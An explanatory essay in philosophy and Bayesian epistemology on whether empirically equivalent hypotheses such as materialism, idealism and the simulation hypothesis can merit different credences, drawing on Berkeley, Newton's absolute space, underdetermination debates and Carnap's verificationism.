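# Can hypotheses that predict the same experiences differ in credibility? Materialism, idealism and simulation

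## The question and the terms needed to state it

Philosophers disagree about what lies behind human experience. Some think it is matter, some think it is mind, and since the arrival of computers some have taken seriously the idea that it is a computation. People who hold these views need not disagree about what they will see, hear or feel next. Two hypotheses are empirically equivalent when they give the same probability to every possible observation. The choice between hypotheses is underdetermined when the evidence does not settle which to believe. Credence is how confident someone is that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The question is whether one of two empirically equivalent hypotheses can still deserve more credence than the other.

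### Four accounts of a table

A woman rests her hand on a wooden table. She sees a brown surface and feels something hard and cool. She expects the table to push back if she presses harder, and to be in the same place if she leaves the room and returns in an hour. She could hold any of at least four beliefs about what the table is without changing those expectations.

If she is a materialist, she holds that everything that exists, including minds, is fundamentally physical. On this view, the table is a large collection of particles, light bounces off it into her eyes, and her seeing it is a physical process. A dualist can give the same account of the table but is not a materialist, because dualists take consciousness to be fundamental as well as matter.

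If she is an idealist, she holds that everything that exists is at bottom mental. She can still accept that there is a table and that other people exist. The classic version of this view comes from the Irish philosopher George Berkeley's *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), which uses the table he was writing on as an example. Berkeley held that saying the table exists means "I see and feel it" or, when he is out of his study, that he would perceive it if he went in or that some other spirit perceives it now. He could not choose what he saw when he opened his eyes in daylight, so he concluded that a more powerful mind, God's, produced it. In his view, God produces these perceptions in a steady order that people call the laws of nature, and by learning this order they come to know that food nourishes and fire warms. A follower of Berkeley is therefore as confident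 as a materialist that the table will resist her hand.

Phenomenalism is the form of idealism according to which physical objects consist in actual and possible experiences. It does not require God. On this view, a rock on Mars that nobody has seen exists because anyone who went to the right spot would have the experience of a rock.

If the woman is a solipsist, she believes that only her own mind exists. The table is a pattern in her experience with nothing behind it, and so are the other people in the house. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, no great philosopher has espoused this view. On a stricter definition, a solipsist can attach no meaning to the idea of experiences other than her own. The last survivor of a nuclear war could correctly believe that hers was the only mind left without being a solipsist in this sense. The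 weaker claim is enough for comparing predictions, but she cannot predict what she will feel next from the bare claim that one mind exists. Her expectations match the materialist's only because she also assumes that her experience will keep the order it has had so far.

Finally, she may accept the simulation hypothesis, the claim that a computation in some other world produces the world she experiences. The table is then something the computer keeps track of, and her hand meets resistance because the program works that way. In *The Simulation Argument* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known writer on this idea, claimed that there is a significant probability that his readers are literally living in a computer simulation. He thought this more plausible than the plot of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power, which he called ridiculous.

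Berkeley asked his readers to suppose a mind that receives, without the help of external bodies, the same sensations as theirs, in the same order and just as vivid. That mind would have all the reasons they have to believe in external bodies, and it would be wrong. Berkeley concluded that those reasons must be weak. Whether this follows depends on whether anything besides sensations can count as a reason to believe in bodies.

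### The real-world hypothesis and materialism

Much of the writing on this problem concerns scepticism about the external world, where the usual contest is between a sceptical hypothesis and the real-world hypothesis rather than between materialism and idealism. A sceptical hypothesis is one on which we have the experiences we do, but most of our ordinary beliefs about the world are false. In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) uses the standard example, in which scientists with a supercomputer stimulate a brain in a vat so that it seems to itself to be living a normal life. He compares this with the real-world hypothesis, which is roughly that he is a normal person perceiving the real world or, more generally, that experiences come from an external world roughly as it appears to be.

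That claim leaves open what the external world is ultimately made of. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines idealism as the thesis that the universe is fundamentally mental, and physicalism (another name for materialism) as the thesis that it is fundamentally physical. He also describes a family of views he calls realist idealism. On these views, the physical world exists independently of anyone's observations and has all the structure that physics finds in it, but the things that have this structure are mental. A realist idealist therefore accepts the real-world hypothesis and rejects materialism.

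Materialism could also be true if the real-world hypothesis were false. A brain, a vat and a supercomputer are physical objects, so a materialist who was a brain in a vat would be right about materialism while being wrong about nearly everything else. Even a good argument that we are not brains in vats would therefore rule out only a rival of the real-world hypothesis. It would not count against idealism, because it would leave open whether the real world is physical or mental.

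Berkeley's idealism resembles one of Huemer's examples of a sceptical scenario, in which God plants false images of physical objects in people's minds and there is no physical world. Berkeley also thought that God produces people's perceptions and that there is no matter behind them. But he took tables to be collections of such perceptions, so he did not think the perceptions were false. The causal story is much the same in both cases, but they differ in whether the ordinary belief "there is a table here" is true.

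Labels can hide these distinctions. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) treats the "physical hypothesis" as the denial of the hypothesis that very advanced civilisations run simulations of the kind Bostrom describes. An idealist who thinks that nobody runs such simulations would have to accept the "physical hypothesis" in this sense. Materialism and the simulation hypothesis are also compatible, since the computer might be a physical machine in a physical world. Any comparison of credences therefore has to begin with two claims that cannot both be true, such as materialism and idealism, or the claim that a computation produces the experienced world and the claim that none does.

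### What evidence does to the odds

Probability theory describes exactly how evidence bears on such a pair. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before we consider the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Huemer calls this last term confusing, and it is, because the likelihood "of a hypothesis" is the probability of the evidence, not of the hypothesis.

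An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows how a likelihood differs from a posterior. Suppose someone is chosen at random from the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. The hypothesis is that this person died during the year, as about 2.4 million did. The evidence is that the person was 75 or older, as about 16.6 million were. Some 1.36 million people belonged to both groups. The likelihood is the share of the dead who were 75 or older, 1.36 out of 2.4, or 57 per cent. The posterior is the share of those aged 75 or older who died, 1.36 out of 16.6, or about 8 per cent.

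Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. For comparing two hypotheses the most convenient version is the odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Here P(H₁ | E) means the probability of H₁ given E, and odds of 4 to 1 mean that the first hypothesis is four times as probable as the second. In the American example, the prior odds of death against survival were about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57 per cent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is about 10, so learning that the person was 75 or older raises the odds of death to about 1 to 11.

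Now suppose that materialism and idealism are empirically equivalent, and that the woman at the table starts out thinking materialism four times as probable (an arbitrary figure). She presses the table and it resists. This had a probability of, say, 0.99 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 4 to 1. The odds would stay the same even if the table melted at her touch, provided that event had the same tiny probability under both hypotheses. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, so any number of these observations would still leave the odds at 4 to 1.

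The ratio between the two credences stays fixed, but their values can change. They are 0.8 and 0.2 only if no other hypothesis has any credence. If they start at 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.5 spread over other views, evidence against those views will raise both, and the first will still be four times the second.

The two probabilities have to be exactly equal, or very nearly so, because small differences compound over many trials. Suppose that idealism gave some outcome a probability of 0.90 and materialism gave it 0.89, and that a thousand independent trials all had that outcome. Together, the trials would favour idealism by a factor of about 71,000, turning odds of 4 to 1 for materialism into odds of nearly 18,000 to 1 against it. If the probabilities were equal, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 however many trials there were.

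This also means that arguing over the evidence cannot bring people closer to agreement. Ordinarily, two people with different priors move closer as they share more evidence, because the likelihood ratios eventually outweigh their starting odds. But if one person starts at 4 to 1 for materialism and another at 4 to 1 for idealism, and the hypotheses are equivalent, they will be as far apart after a lifetime of shared observation as they were at the start.

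### Why equal evidence does not mean equal credence

Equal likelihoods do not make the two hypotheses equally credible, since the odds in the example stayed at 4 to 1. Anyone who ends with even odds must have started with them, and needs a reason for having done so. The reason usually offered is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Whether the principle applies depends on what counts as a reason. If the simplicity of a hypothesis counts, equal likelihoods are not enough for the principle to apply. The probabilities it assigns also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating materialism and idealism as two options gives each a half, but Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of idealism, according to whether the fundamental minds belong to particles, to creatures such as humans, or to the cosmos as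 a whole. Counting these separately would give materialism a quarter.

Much therefore depends on where priors come from, and Bayesians disagree about that. Some, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, take priors to express a person's own degrees of belief. On that view, two people who start with odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 may both be rational, and it is hard to see in what sense either hypothesis deserves more credence. Others think that priors should be based on reasons. According to *Inductive Logic*, they should reflect how simple a hypothesis is, whether it is too ad hoc and whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism. Huemer goes further and holds that there are logical probabilities, which people can partly grasp by intuition before any experience. Berkeley thought the notion of matter existing unperceived contained a contradiction, so he would have rejected any such odds.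 A contradiction has probability zero, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

Philosophers have answered the question in four main ways:

- The predictions differ after all. Huemer argues this about the bare hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat, which leaves open what the scientists make the brain experience.
- The hypotheses are one hypothesis in two wordings. If statements about tables just are statements about possible experiences, as some phenomenalists hold, a dispute over whether there is a table in addition to the experiences has no content.
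- Priors or explanatory merits rank them. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) defends very low priors for evil demons, brains in vats and dreams, on the ground that these hypotheses need extra details on top of simple physical laws and initial conditions.
- Nothing ranks them, and one should suspend judgement.

A person can give different answers for different pairs, and might say that predictions count against the brain in a vat but that nothing favours materialism over idealism. Suspending judgement also differs from having a credence of one half. Schupbach (2018), reviewing *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism* by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, reports Shogenji's argument that favourable priors do not answer the sceptic. The sceptic claims only that there is no good reason to assent to either hypothesis, not that anyone is a brain in a vat. The believer in the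 real world therefore has to beat the non-committal claim that one hypothesis or the other is true, which is always at least as probable as the believer's own. With odds of 4 to 1 and no third possibility, the favoured hypothesis has a credence of 0.8 and the non-committal claim has a credence of 1. An obvious reply is that belief requires only a high enough credence, and that several claims can pass the threshold together. Ranking the two hypotheses would still not settle whether 0.8 is high enough.

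## What it means for two hypotheses to predict the same observations

An observation leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged only if both give it the same probability. People also say that hypotheses "make the same predictions" in a weaker sense, and then evidence can still favour one of them.

### Fitting the evidence, entailing it and giving it a probability

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls two theories data equivalent when both are consistent with everything people have observed so far. He credits the physicist Pierre Duhem with showing that every accepted scientific theory has a data-equivalent rival, but Worrall sees no reason to think that the evidence supports the rival equally well.

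The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses the invented colour word "grue" as an example. An object is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2030, or if it is blue and the time is 2030 or later. Every green emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different observations in 2030.

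A stricter requirement is that the hypotheses entail the same observations. A hypothesis entails a statement when the statement must be true if the hypothesis is true. Many philosophers of science define empirical equivalence this way. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin (1991) describe the traditional view as being that two theories are equivalent when they have the same observational consequences. The sense of empirical equivalence needed for the odds is stricter still, because both hypotheses must give the same probability to every possible observation.

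Two hypotheses can fit the same data and entail the same observations, yet give future observations different probabilities. Suppose someone has tossed a coin a hundred times and got heads about half the time. One hypothesis is that the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss. Another is that it is 0.5 for the first hundred tosses and 0.9 from then on, because a weight inside the coin comes loose. Both hypotheses fit the hundred tosses and give that sequence the same probability. They also entail the same observations, since neither rules out any sequence of heads and tails. But the probability that the next ten tosses all come up heads is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the first hypothesis and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under the second. If they do, the likelihood ratio is about 357 in favour of the loose weight.

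Laudan and Leplin also use the example of a biased coin, and suggest that the hypothesis of bias entails something like an improbably long run of heads over many trials. But the hypothesis only makes such a run very probable, since a coin biased towards heads could still come up tails every time. A definition based on entailment therefore leaves out much of the evidence that bears on a hypothesis.

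"Every possible observation" has to include combinations of observations. Suppose two fair coins are either independent or linked by a magnet so that they always land alike. Each coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads under both hypotheses, but the probability of two heads is 0.25 if the coins are independent and 0.5 if they are linked. "Every possible observation" also has to include observations that nobody ever makes. If the people running a simulation might announce themselves to its inhabitants, and a similar announcement is less likely in an unsimulated world, then the simulation hypothesis and its rival make different predictions even if nobody ever makes an announcement. Each day without one is slight evidence against that version of the simulation hypothesis.

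According to *Notes to Inductive Logic*, people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence are using the same words for empirically distinct hypotheses. Two followers of Berkeley might both hold that God produces their perceptions, but one expects a regular world and the other frequent miracles. At most one of their views predicts the same observations as a given version of materialism.

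### Newton's theory at rest and in motion

The standard example of empirical equivalence comes from Newton's mechanics. Newton believed in absolute space, whose points keep their identity over time. If it exists, a body has an absolute velocity through it as well as a velocity relative to other bodies. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared two versions of Newton's theory that predict the same observations. In one, which Newton favoured, the centre of gravity of the solar system is at absolute rest. In the other, it moves at some constant absolute velocity. Philosophers often state the example for the whole universe instead of the solar system.

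Newton's laws show why no experiment can separate the two. For bodies that attract one another by gravity,

mᵢaᵢ = Σⱼ G mᵢmⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) / |xⱼ − xᵢ|³

Here mᵢ, xᵢ and aᵢ are the mass, position and acceleration of body i, G is the gravitational constant, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. If every body is given the same extra constant velocity u, its position at time t becomes xᵢ + ut. The right-hand side stays the same because it depends on differences between positions, so ut cancels out. The left-hand side stays the same because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and adding a constant to a velocity doesn't affect that rate. Every motion that is possible in a universe at rest is therefore possible in one moving at u, with the same distances between bodies at every moment. The same is true for the other forces in Newton's mechanics. A measuring device cannot detect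 the difference, because its reading is the position of one thing relative to another, such as a needle on a dial.

Absolute acceleration, unlike absolute velocity, has observable effects. Newton argued that only absolute space could explain the behaviour of water in a rotating bucket, and rotation is a form of acceleration. The philosopher of physics DiSalle explains that Newton's laws concern force, mass and acceleration, while absolute space adds a distinction between rest and uniform motion that makes no physical difference.

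The two versions give the same probabilities only if they also agree about how the bodies were first arranged. Newton's laws don't give a probability for an eclipse tomorrow without assumptions about where the sun, moon and earth are today. The two versions can make the same assumptions.

Van Fraassen used the example to support a view he called constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that he distinguished believing a theory from accepting it. Believing a theory means thinking it true, while accepting it means believing only that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working within it. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including events that nobody will ever observe. A scientific realist holds that science aims at true theories and that accepting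 one involves believing it, whereas van Fraassen held that science aims only at empirical adequacy. On his account, a physicist can use Newton's theory to plan experiments and explain results without any opinion about whether the solar system is at absolute rest. The woman at the table could likewise accept materialism, reasoning and planning with it, without believing it.

Accepting a theory requires less credence than believing it. A true theory is empirically adequate, so credence in its adequacy can never be lower than credence in its truth. Someone who assigns credence 0.3 to the version of Newton's theory with absolute rest and 0.3 to a version with one particular absolute velocity must assign at least 0.6 to the claim that Newton's theory is empirically adequate, because it is adequate if either version is true.

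One reply is that the example exposes a fault in Newton's theory. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, calls absolute velocity superfluous, because physicists never need it to derive an observation. They can drop it by using neo-Newtonian space-time. There, any two events have a definite separation in time, and simultaneous events have a definite distance between them, but there is no fact about whether an event today happens in the same place as one yesterday. Velocity is therefore not absolute, but acceleration still is, because all observers who move without acceleration agree on how much a velocity changes. A train that reaches 30 metres per second from a standstill in a minute has an average acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. An observer moving steadily along the track at 10 metres per second sees the train's velocity go from −10 to 20 and calculates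 the same acceleration.

In Acuña's view, the theory had equivalent versions only because it included this superfluous quantity, and they disappear when it is removed. The reply works because nothing else in the theory depends on absolute velocity. But no observation shows that absolute space does not exist. Physicists who drop absolute space rely on the principle that a quantity with no observable effects probably represents nothing. That principle is a reason to prefer one account to another with the same predictions.

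### From equivalence to underdetermination

The argument from empirical equivalence to underdetermination has three premises:

1. Every theory has a rival that is incompatible with it and empirically equivalent to it.
2. Any possible evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally.
3. Only evidence can justify believing one theory rather than another.

It follows that nobody is justified in believing any theory rather than its equivalent rival. *Constructive Empiricism* advises van Fraassen's followers not to use this argument, although many readers attribute it to him. His view concerns the aim of science rather than what individuals may believe. He thinks that any belief is rational if it does not make a person inconsistent or incoherent, so he allows people to go beyond the evidence and believe a theory true.

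The Newton example concerns a single theory, so it cannot establish the first premise. Newton-Smith's *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* argues that incompatible theories can agree on all actual and possible observations, but the premise requires every theory to have such a rival. Some philosophers have tried to give general methods for constructing such rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes three from André Kukla. Given any theory T, one can suppose that T is false but all its observable consequences are true, that the world behaves as T describes only while someone is observing it, or that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T appear true.

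The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that these hypotheses are versions of Descartes' evil demon. They threaten every belief about the world equally, so they raise no special problem for science. This is a fair defense of physics, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to believe in the external world, because the demon is the alternative they are considering.

A list of the observable consequences of a theory T does not count as a rival to T. As Laudan and Leplin point out, T entails the list, so anyone who believes T also believes the list. Kukla's first recipe adds to the list the claim that T is false. The result is incompatible with T but does not explain why T's predictions keep coming true.

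Some less artificial cases come from physics. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that general relativity permits universes that differ in overall shape in ways no observer could detect, even one who lived for ever. Most philosophers of science doubt that a few examples from mathematical physics show that theories in general are likely to have equivalent rivals. This dispute hardly matters for materialism and idealism, because someone deciding whether to believe materialism faces the problem if it has even one equivalent rival, and idealism is one.

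### How auxiliary assumptions affect equivalence

Laudan and Leplin doubted that anyone can safely call two theories equivalent in the first place. They gave two reasons.

Two theories that agree about everything observable today may disagree about something that becomes observable later, because new instruments let people detect things that were once purely theoretical.

The second is that a theory usually yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as claims about the surroundings and the instruments. These assumptions change too. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close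 to the sun. There was no such planet, and the deviation remained unexplained until Einstein developed general relativity.

Laudan and Leplin applied this to the Newton example by inventing the bason, a particle that absolute motion produces. If physicists had good independent reasons to believe in basons, they could measure the absolute velocity of the universe by counting them. Defenders of absolute rest could reply that basons arise spontaneously, or that absolute motion also produces antibasons that destroy them. Laudan and Leplin conceded that such additions would restore the equivalence, although the defenders of rest would have to stipulate the frequency of basons, which their opponents could explain. They concluded that any judgment of equivalence depends on the science of its time and may turn out to be wrong.

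The most obvious reply is that a theory can have different equivalent rivals at different times. If it always has at least one, anyone who believes it always faces the problem of underdetermination. A more ambitious reply compares whole theories of the world. Acuña discusses the version by Carl Hoefer and Alex Rosenberg (1994), who limit the problem to theories that account for all observations, past, present and future. Such a theory already contains every auxiliary assumption, so no outside discovery could add to its predictions. Evidence also couldn't count for or against it through a more general theory, because there is none.

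Acuña accepts that the choice between two equivalent theories of this kind would be underdetermined, but he objects that nobody could know they had such a theory, because a new kind of phenomenon might always turn up that the supposedly complete theory does not cover. Samir Okasha objects that people cannot divide such a theory into observational and theoretical parts, because the same term may be observational in one context and theoretical in another.

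Acuña's objection is weaker against materialism and idealism than against two rival theories of light. Neither materialism nor idealism alone implies anything about how hard a table feels. To get predictions, the materialist adds all of physics. An idealist who believes in a mind-independent world with the structure physics describes can add the same physics. If physicists discover something new, both can add that too, so their views can remain equivalent even if neither ever has a complete theory. A discovery could separate them if it played the same role as the bason, connecting the difference between mind and matter to something people can observe.

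Equivalence between the completed theories does not carry over automatically to materialism and idealism themselves. The probability that a bare hypothesis H gives to evidence E is an average over the auxiliary assumptions A that might accompany it:

P(E | H) = Σ P(E | H, A) × P(A | H)

Materialism with stable laws and idealism with stable laws may give E the same probability. But if stable laws are more likely on one view than on the other, materialism and idealism themselves may give E different probabilities. Anyone who claims that two hypotheses are equivalent should therefore specify which assumptions come with each.

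### Whether evidence supports equivalent theories equally

Laudan and Leplin begin their attack on the second premise by pointing out that evidence can support a hypothesis that does not entail it. The theory of continental drift implies that every region of the earth once had a different climate, and that the magnetism of old rocks does not line up with the present magnetic pole. Studies of rocks in the 1950s and 1960s confirmed the claim about magnetism. Laudan and Leplin argue that this supported continental drift and, through it, the claim about climates, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. The studies would not have supported a rival hypothesis that had the same consequences about climate but no connection to continental drift.

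A hypothesis can also entail the evidence without being supported by it. They imagine a television preacher who claims that reading scripture brings on puberty. He cites a thousand boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, who read it from the age of seven and had all reached puberty by sixteen. His hypothesis predicts this result, but boys reach puberty by that age anyway, so the result is about as likely if the hypothesis is false, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.

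Laudan and Leplin's reasoning about continental drift relies on the principle that whatever raises our confidence in a theory also raises our confidence in what it entails. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) argues that evidence for a theory, or for one of its consequences, does not in general support its other consequences. For example, a theory might consist of two claims, that a certain coin is biased and that it rained in Lima yesterday. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the theory has a probability of 0.25. Learning that it rained raises the theory's probability to 0.5, but the probability that the coin is biased stays at 0.5. The rocks do support the claim about climates, but only because moving continents would explain both.

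Even where Laudan and Leplin's reasoning works, it does not separate hypotheses that give the same probability to every possible observation. In one of their examples, learning that a habitual drunk cut the die used to mint a coin could support the hypothesis that the coin is biased. The hypothesis does not entail this fact, but it does affect the probability of observing it. If 2 per cent of biased coins and 0.5 per cent of fair ones come from such dies, the discovery multiplies the odds of bias by 4. The hypotheses of bias and fairness are therefore not equivalent in the probabilistic sense. Laudan and Leplin show that theories with the same consequences may differ in evidential support. If the theories also give the same probability to all evidence, including evidence about die-cutters and rocks, the second premise holds, in the sense that no observation can change their relative odds.

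### Whether only evidence can justify a preference

The third premise is too demanding if "evidence" means what people have observed so far. *Constructive Empiricism* reports an objection by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, which compares two claims about a theory. One is that the theory is adequate to everything observable, past, present and future, and the other is that it is adequate to everything observed until now. Present evidence does not favour either claim over the other. If that were enough to rule out belief, nobody could believe that a theory will go on working, which is what van Fraassen's physicist believes in accepting it. Likewise, anyone who expects emeralds to stay green in 2030 relies on something besides past observations, since those fit "grue" equally well.

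In terms of probability, evidence can only change odds that a person already has, so someone who expects emeralds to stay green must have started with a prior in favour of green. A defender of the third premise could allow such priors in predicting the future but forbid them in choosing between equivalent theories. The defender would argue that experience can correct a bad prior about emeralds, since people will look at them in 2030, but can never correct a bad prior about absolute velocity. Earman offers a related reason to take underdetermination seriously. He shows that Bayesian methods have special difficulties with hypotheses that go beyond the language of the evidence, so someone can worry about those hypotheses without doubting induction in general. Yet any correction of the emerald prior would come only later. A person who bets on green emeralds today doesn't have the observations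 of 2030, and if the bet is reasonable, priors can be reasonable before experience has checked them.

Scientists also prefer theories for being simple, unified or explanatory. Van Fraassen counts these as practical advantages that don't make a theory more likely to be true. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that such virtues can help resolve actual cases of underdetermination in science. If any of these virtues does make a theory more likely to be true, the third premise is false.

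Background knowledge can also give us a reason to prefer one of two hypotheses that predict the same observations. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach noted that one can keep any geometry of space by adding a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments alike. Richard Boyd replied, in a passage that Acuña quotes, that such a force is implausible because it is so unlike the forces physicists know, which arise from matter or its motion. Physicists can compare a proposed force with known ones, but nobody has a collection of universes, some made of matter and some of mind, to compare with ours.

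### What counts as an observation

All these arguments assume that it is clear what counts as an observation, but philosophers disagree about this. Laudan and Leplin allowed instruments to extend what is observable, while van Fraassen counted only what people can perceive unaided. *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on his account, someone looking through a microscope sees an image rather than a cell, and that a believer and an agnostic about cells interpret this image differently.

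Both accounts treat a table as observable, which causes trouble when one of the hypotheses is sceptical. If "there is a table in the room" reports an observation, then the real-world hypothesis and the hypothesis that the woman is a brain in a vat do not predict the same observations, because on the second there need be no table. She could then refute the sceptic by looking, but only by assuming that she has observed a table, which is what the sceptic questions. To avoid assuming this, she has to describe her evidence in a way both sides can accept, such as by saying that there seems to her to be a table.

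Whether materialism and idealism predict the same observations can depend on how we describe those observations. Suppose the woman puts her hand on the table while a scanner records her brain activity. The scanner prints a trace, she says that the table feels cool, and she feels the coolness. We could treat the trace, her report or the feeling as the evidence.

If the evidence is the trace, a materialist and an idealist who accept the same physics expect the same evidence. The same is true if her words are included, because they are sounds her muscles produce in response to signals from her brain, and the shared physics covers those. A scientist who admits only instrument readings and spoken reports will therefore find the two views equivalent.

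The felt coolness is harder to account for. A materialist who thinks that coolness is a certain brain process will say that anyone who predicts the process has predicted the feeling. An opponent who thinks that the same process could have occurred without any feeling will say that materialism predicts the trace and the words but gives the feeling a lower probability. Whether consciousness is evidence against materialism depends on who is right. Scanner readings and spoken reports can't settle this, because both sides expect the same ones.

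Whether two hypotheses predict the same observations also depends on whose experience counts. Laudan and Leplin mention the old puzzle of the inverted spectrum, in which one person sees red where another sees green, although both call tomatoes red. Suppose Anna and Ben sort fruit alike and give the same answers to every question. Ben's experience of colour might match Anna's or be inverted. Anna's own experience is the same either way, and Ben cannot compare his with hers. The two hypotheses differ about what experiences there are in the world, but nobody can observe all of those experiences. The hypotheses are equivalent if an observation must be available to a single person, but not if every experience that anyone has counts as evidence. Similarly, a solipsist predicts that other people feel nothing. Nobody can check this by observing someone else, but any other person who exists can refute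 it from their own experience.

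## Whether hypotheses with the same predictions are really different

Two hypotheses may make the same predictions because they are the same hypothesis worded differently. If so, it makes no sense to divide credence between them, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a table is more likely to be one metre or 100 centimetres long.

### Carnap's two geographers

In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the more radical claim that whatever realism and idealism add to their shared predictions has no meaning. He imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They use the same methods and get the same answer. If they find the mountain, they agree about its position, shape and height. They disagree only as philosophers, when the realist says that the mountain is real and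 the idealist replies that only their perceptions of it are. Neither proposes an experiment that could show who is right.

Carnap's argument depends on a criterion for when a statement has meaning. He counts an experience as supporting a statement if the statement describes that experience, or follows by deduction or induction from such a description together with earlier experiences. A statement has factual content if people can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its negation, and can describe what it would be like. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" has factual content because anyone can go and look. So does "there is a shade of red that terrifies whoever sees it". Nobody knows how to find such a shade, but people can easily imagine seeing it and being afraid.

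Carnap's example of a statement without factual content is that Jupiter is sitting in a cloud, although nothing perceptible, including the cloud's appearance, reveals him. He argued that anyone who accepts this as meaningful will struggle to find a principled reason to reject "this rock is sad", "this triangle is virtuous" or even "Berlin horse blue". He thought the geographers' philosophical claims were also meaningless, and so could not be false.

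Verificationism is the view that a statement's meaning depends on how experience could confirm or refute it. In *Realism and Anti-Realism in Young Carnap*, Friedl (2021) notes that Carnap and other members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, credited the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Friedl also quotes the historian Alberto Coffa, who wrote that the Circle's dismissal of the realism debate was "widely accepted in Vienna and widely regarded as absurd most everywhere else".

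Carnap offered a possible explanation for why the debate seems meaningful. Someone who says "that bench is small" may picture a green bench without mentioning its colour. Likewise, someone who says that the mountain is real may be expressing a feeling, for example that the mountain is unfamiliar or resists his will.

If Carnap was right, the woman at the table cannot give realism odds of 4 to 1 in favour, or even odds, because only a statement that could be true or false can have a probability. Unlike Carnap's idealist, Berkeley and Chalmers's realist idealists do not deny that the mountain is real. But they still disagree with the materialist about what it ultimately is, and Carnap's criterion applies to that dispute too if no conceivable experience bears on it.

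### Objections to verificationism

The claim that statements without factual content are meaningless seems to fail its own test, because it is hard to conceive of an experience that would support it. *Elimination of Metaphysics* argues that the principles logical positivists such as Carnap used against metaphysics have "rather catastrophic" consequences for positivism itself.

Carnap could reply that the criterion is a rule for using language, which he recommends because the empirical sciences already follow it. A rule is neither true nor false, so it does not need factual content. But a realist can reject the recommendation without getting any fact wrong.

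Carnap's later work moved in this direction, as the philosopher André Carus explains in a reply to Yuval Avnur (2016) on a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. Carnap came to treat questions about existence as practical questions about which language to use. Otto Neurath, a Marxist in the Vienna Circle, thought a materialist language was better for practical and political purposes. Carnap was willing to use that language but saw no reason to become a materialist in the literal sense. Avnur instead treats materialism and idealism as literal claims. He advises someone who finds them equally likely, and sees no third option, to give each a credence of one half.

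Claims about the past are a problem for strict forms of verificationism. Nobody can now test the claim that Julius Caesar sneezed twice on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but it is surely true or false. Carnap's criterion allows for such cases, because a person standing next to Caesar would have heard him. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the harder example of a claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. No experience we ever have will bear on this claim, yet Yudkowsky calls it meaningful and false. Carnap could agree only if he let us imagine an observer who could survive at the centre of the sun.

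The more freely we imagine observers, the harder it becomes to exclude the realist's claim. For example, someone might imagine a mind that can directly perceive whether there is matter behind the mountain. Carnap would ask what this perception would be like. That is hard to answer, because an idealist could treat whatever the mind perceived as another experience.

Carnap's definition of support causes him more trouble, because it allows inductive arguments. Many realists think that the regularity of experience is a good inductive reason to believe in objects that exist unperceived. If they are right, experience supports realism, so realism has factual content by his definition. He can call realism meaningless only if he first shows that every such argument fails.

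In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Willard Van Orman Quine rejected the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. He held that we test statements against experience together rather than one at a time, as astronomers tested Newton's theory together with the assumption that there were only seven planets. If he is right, realism is not meaningless just because it predicts nothing on its own.

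Other minds are the hardest case for Carnap. He held that "A is joyful" has the same factual content as a statement about A's expressions, movements and words, or about how A would react under certain conditions. He thought the word "joyful" adds only an image of joy, which the speaker takes from her own experience.

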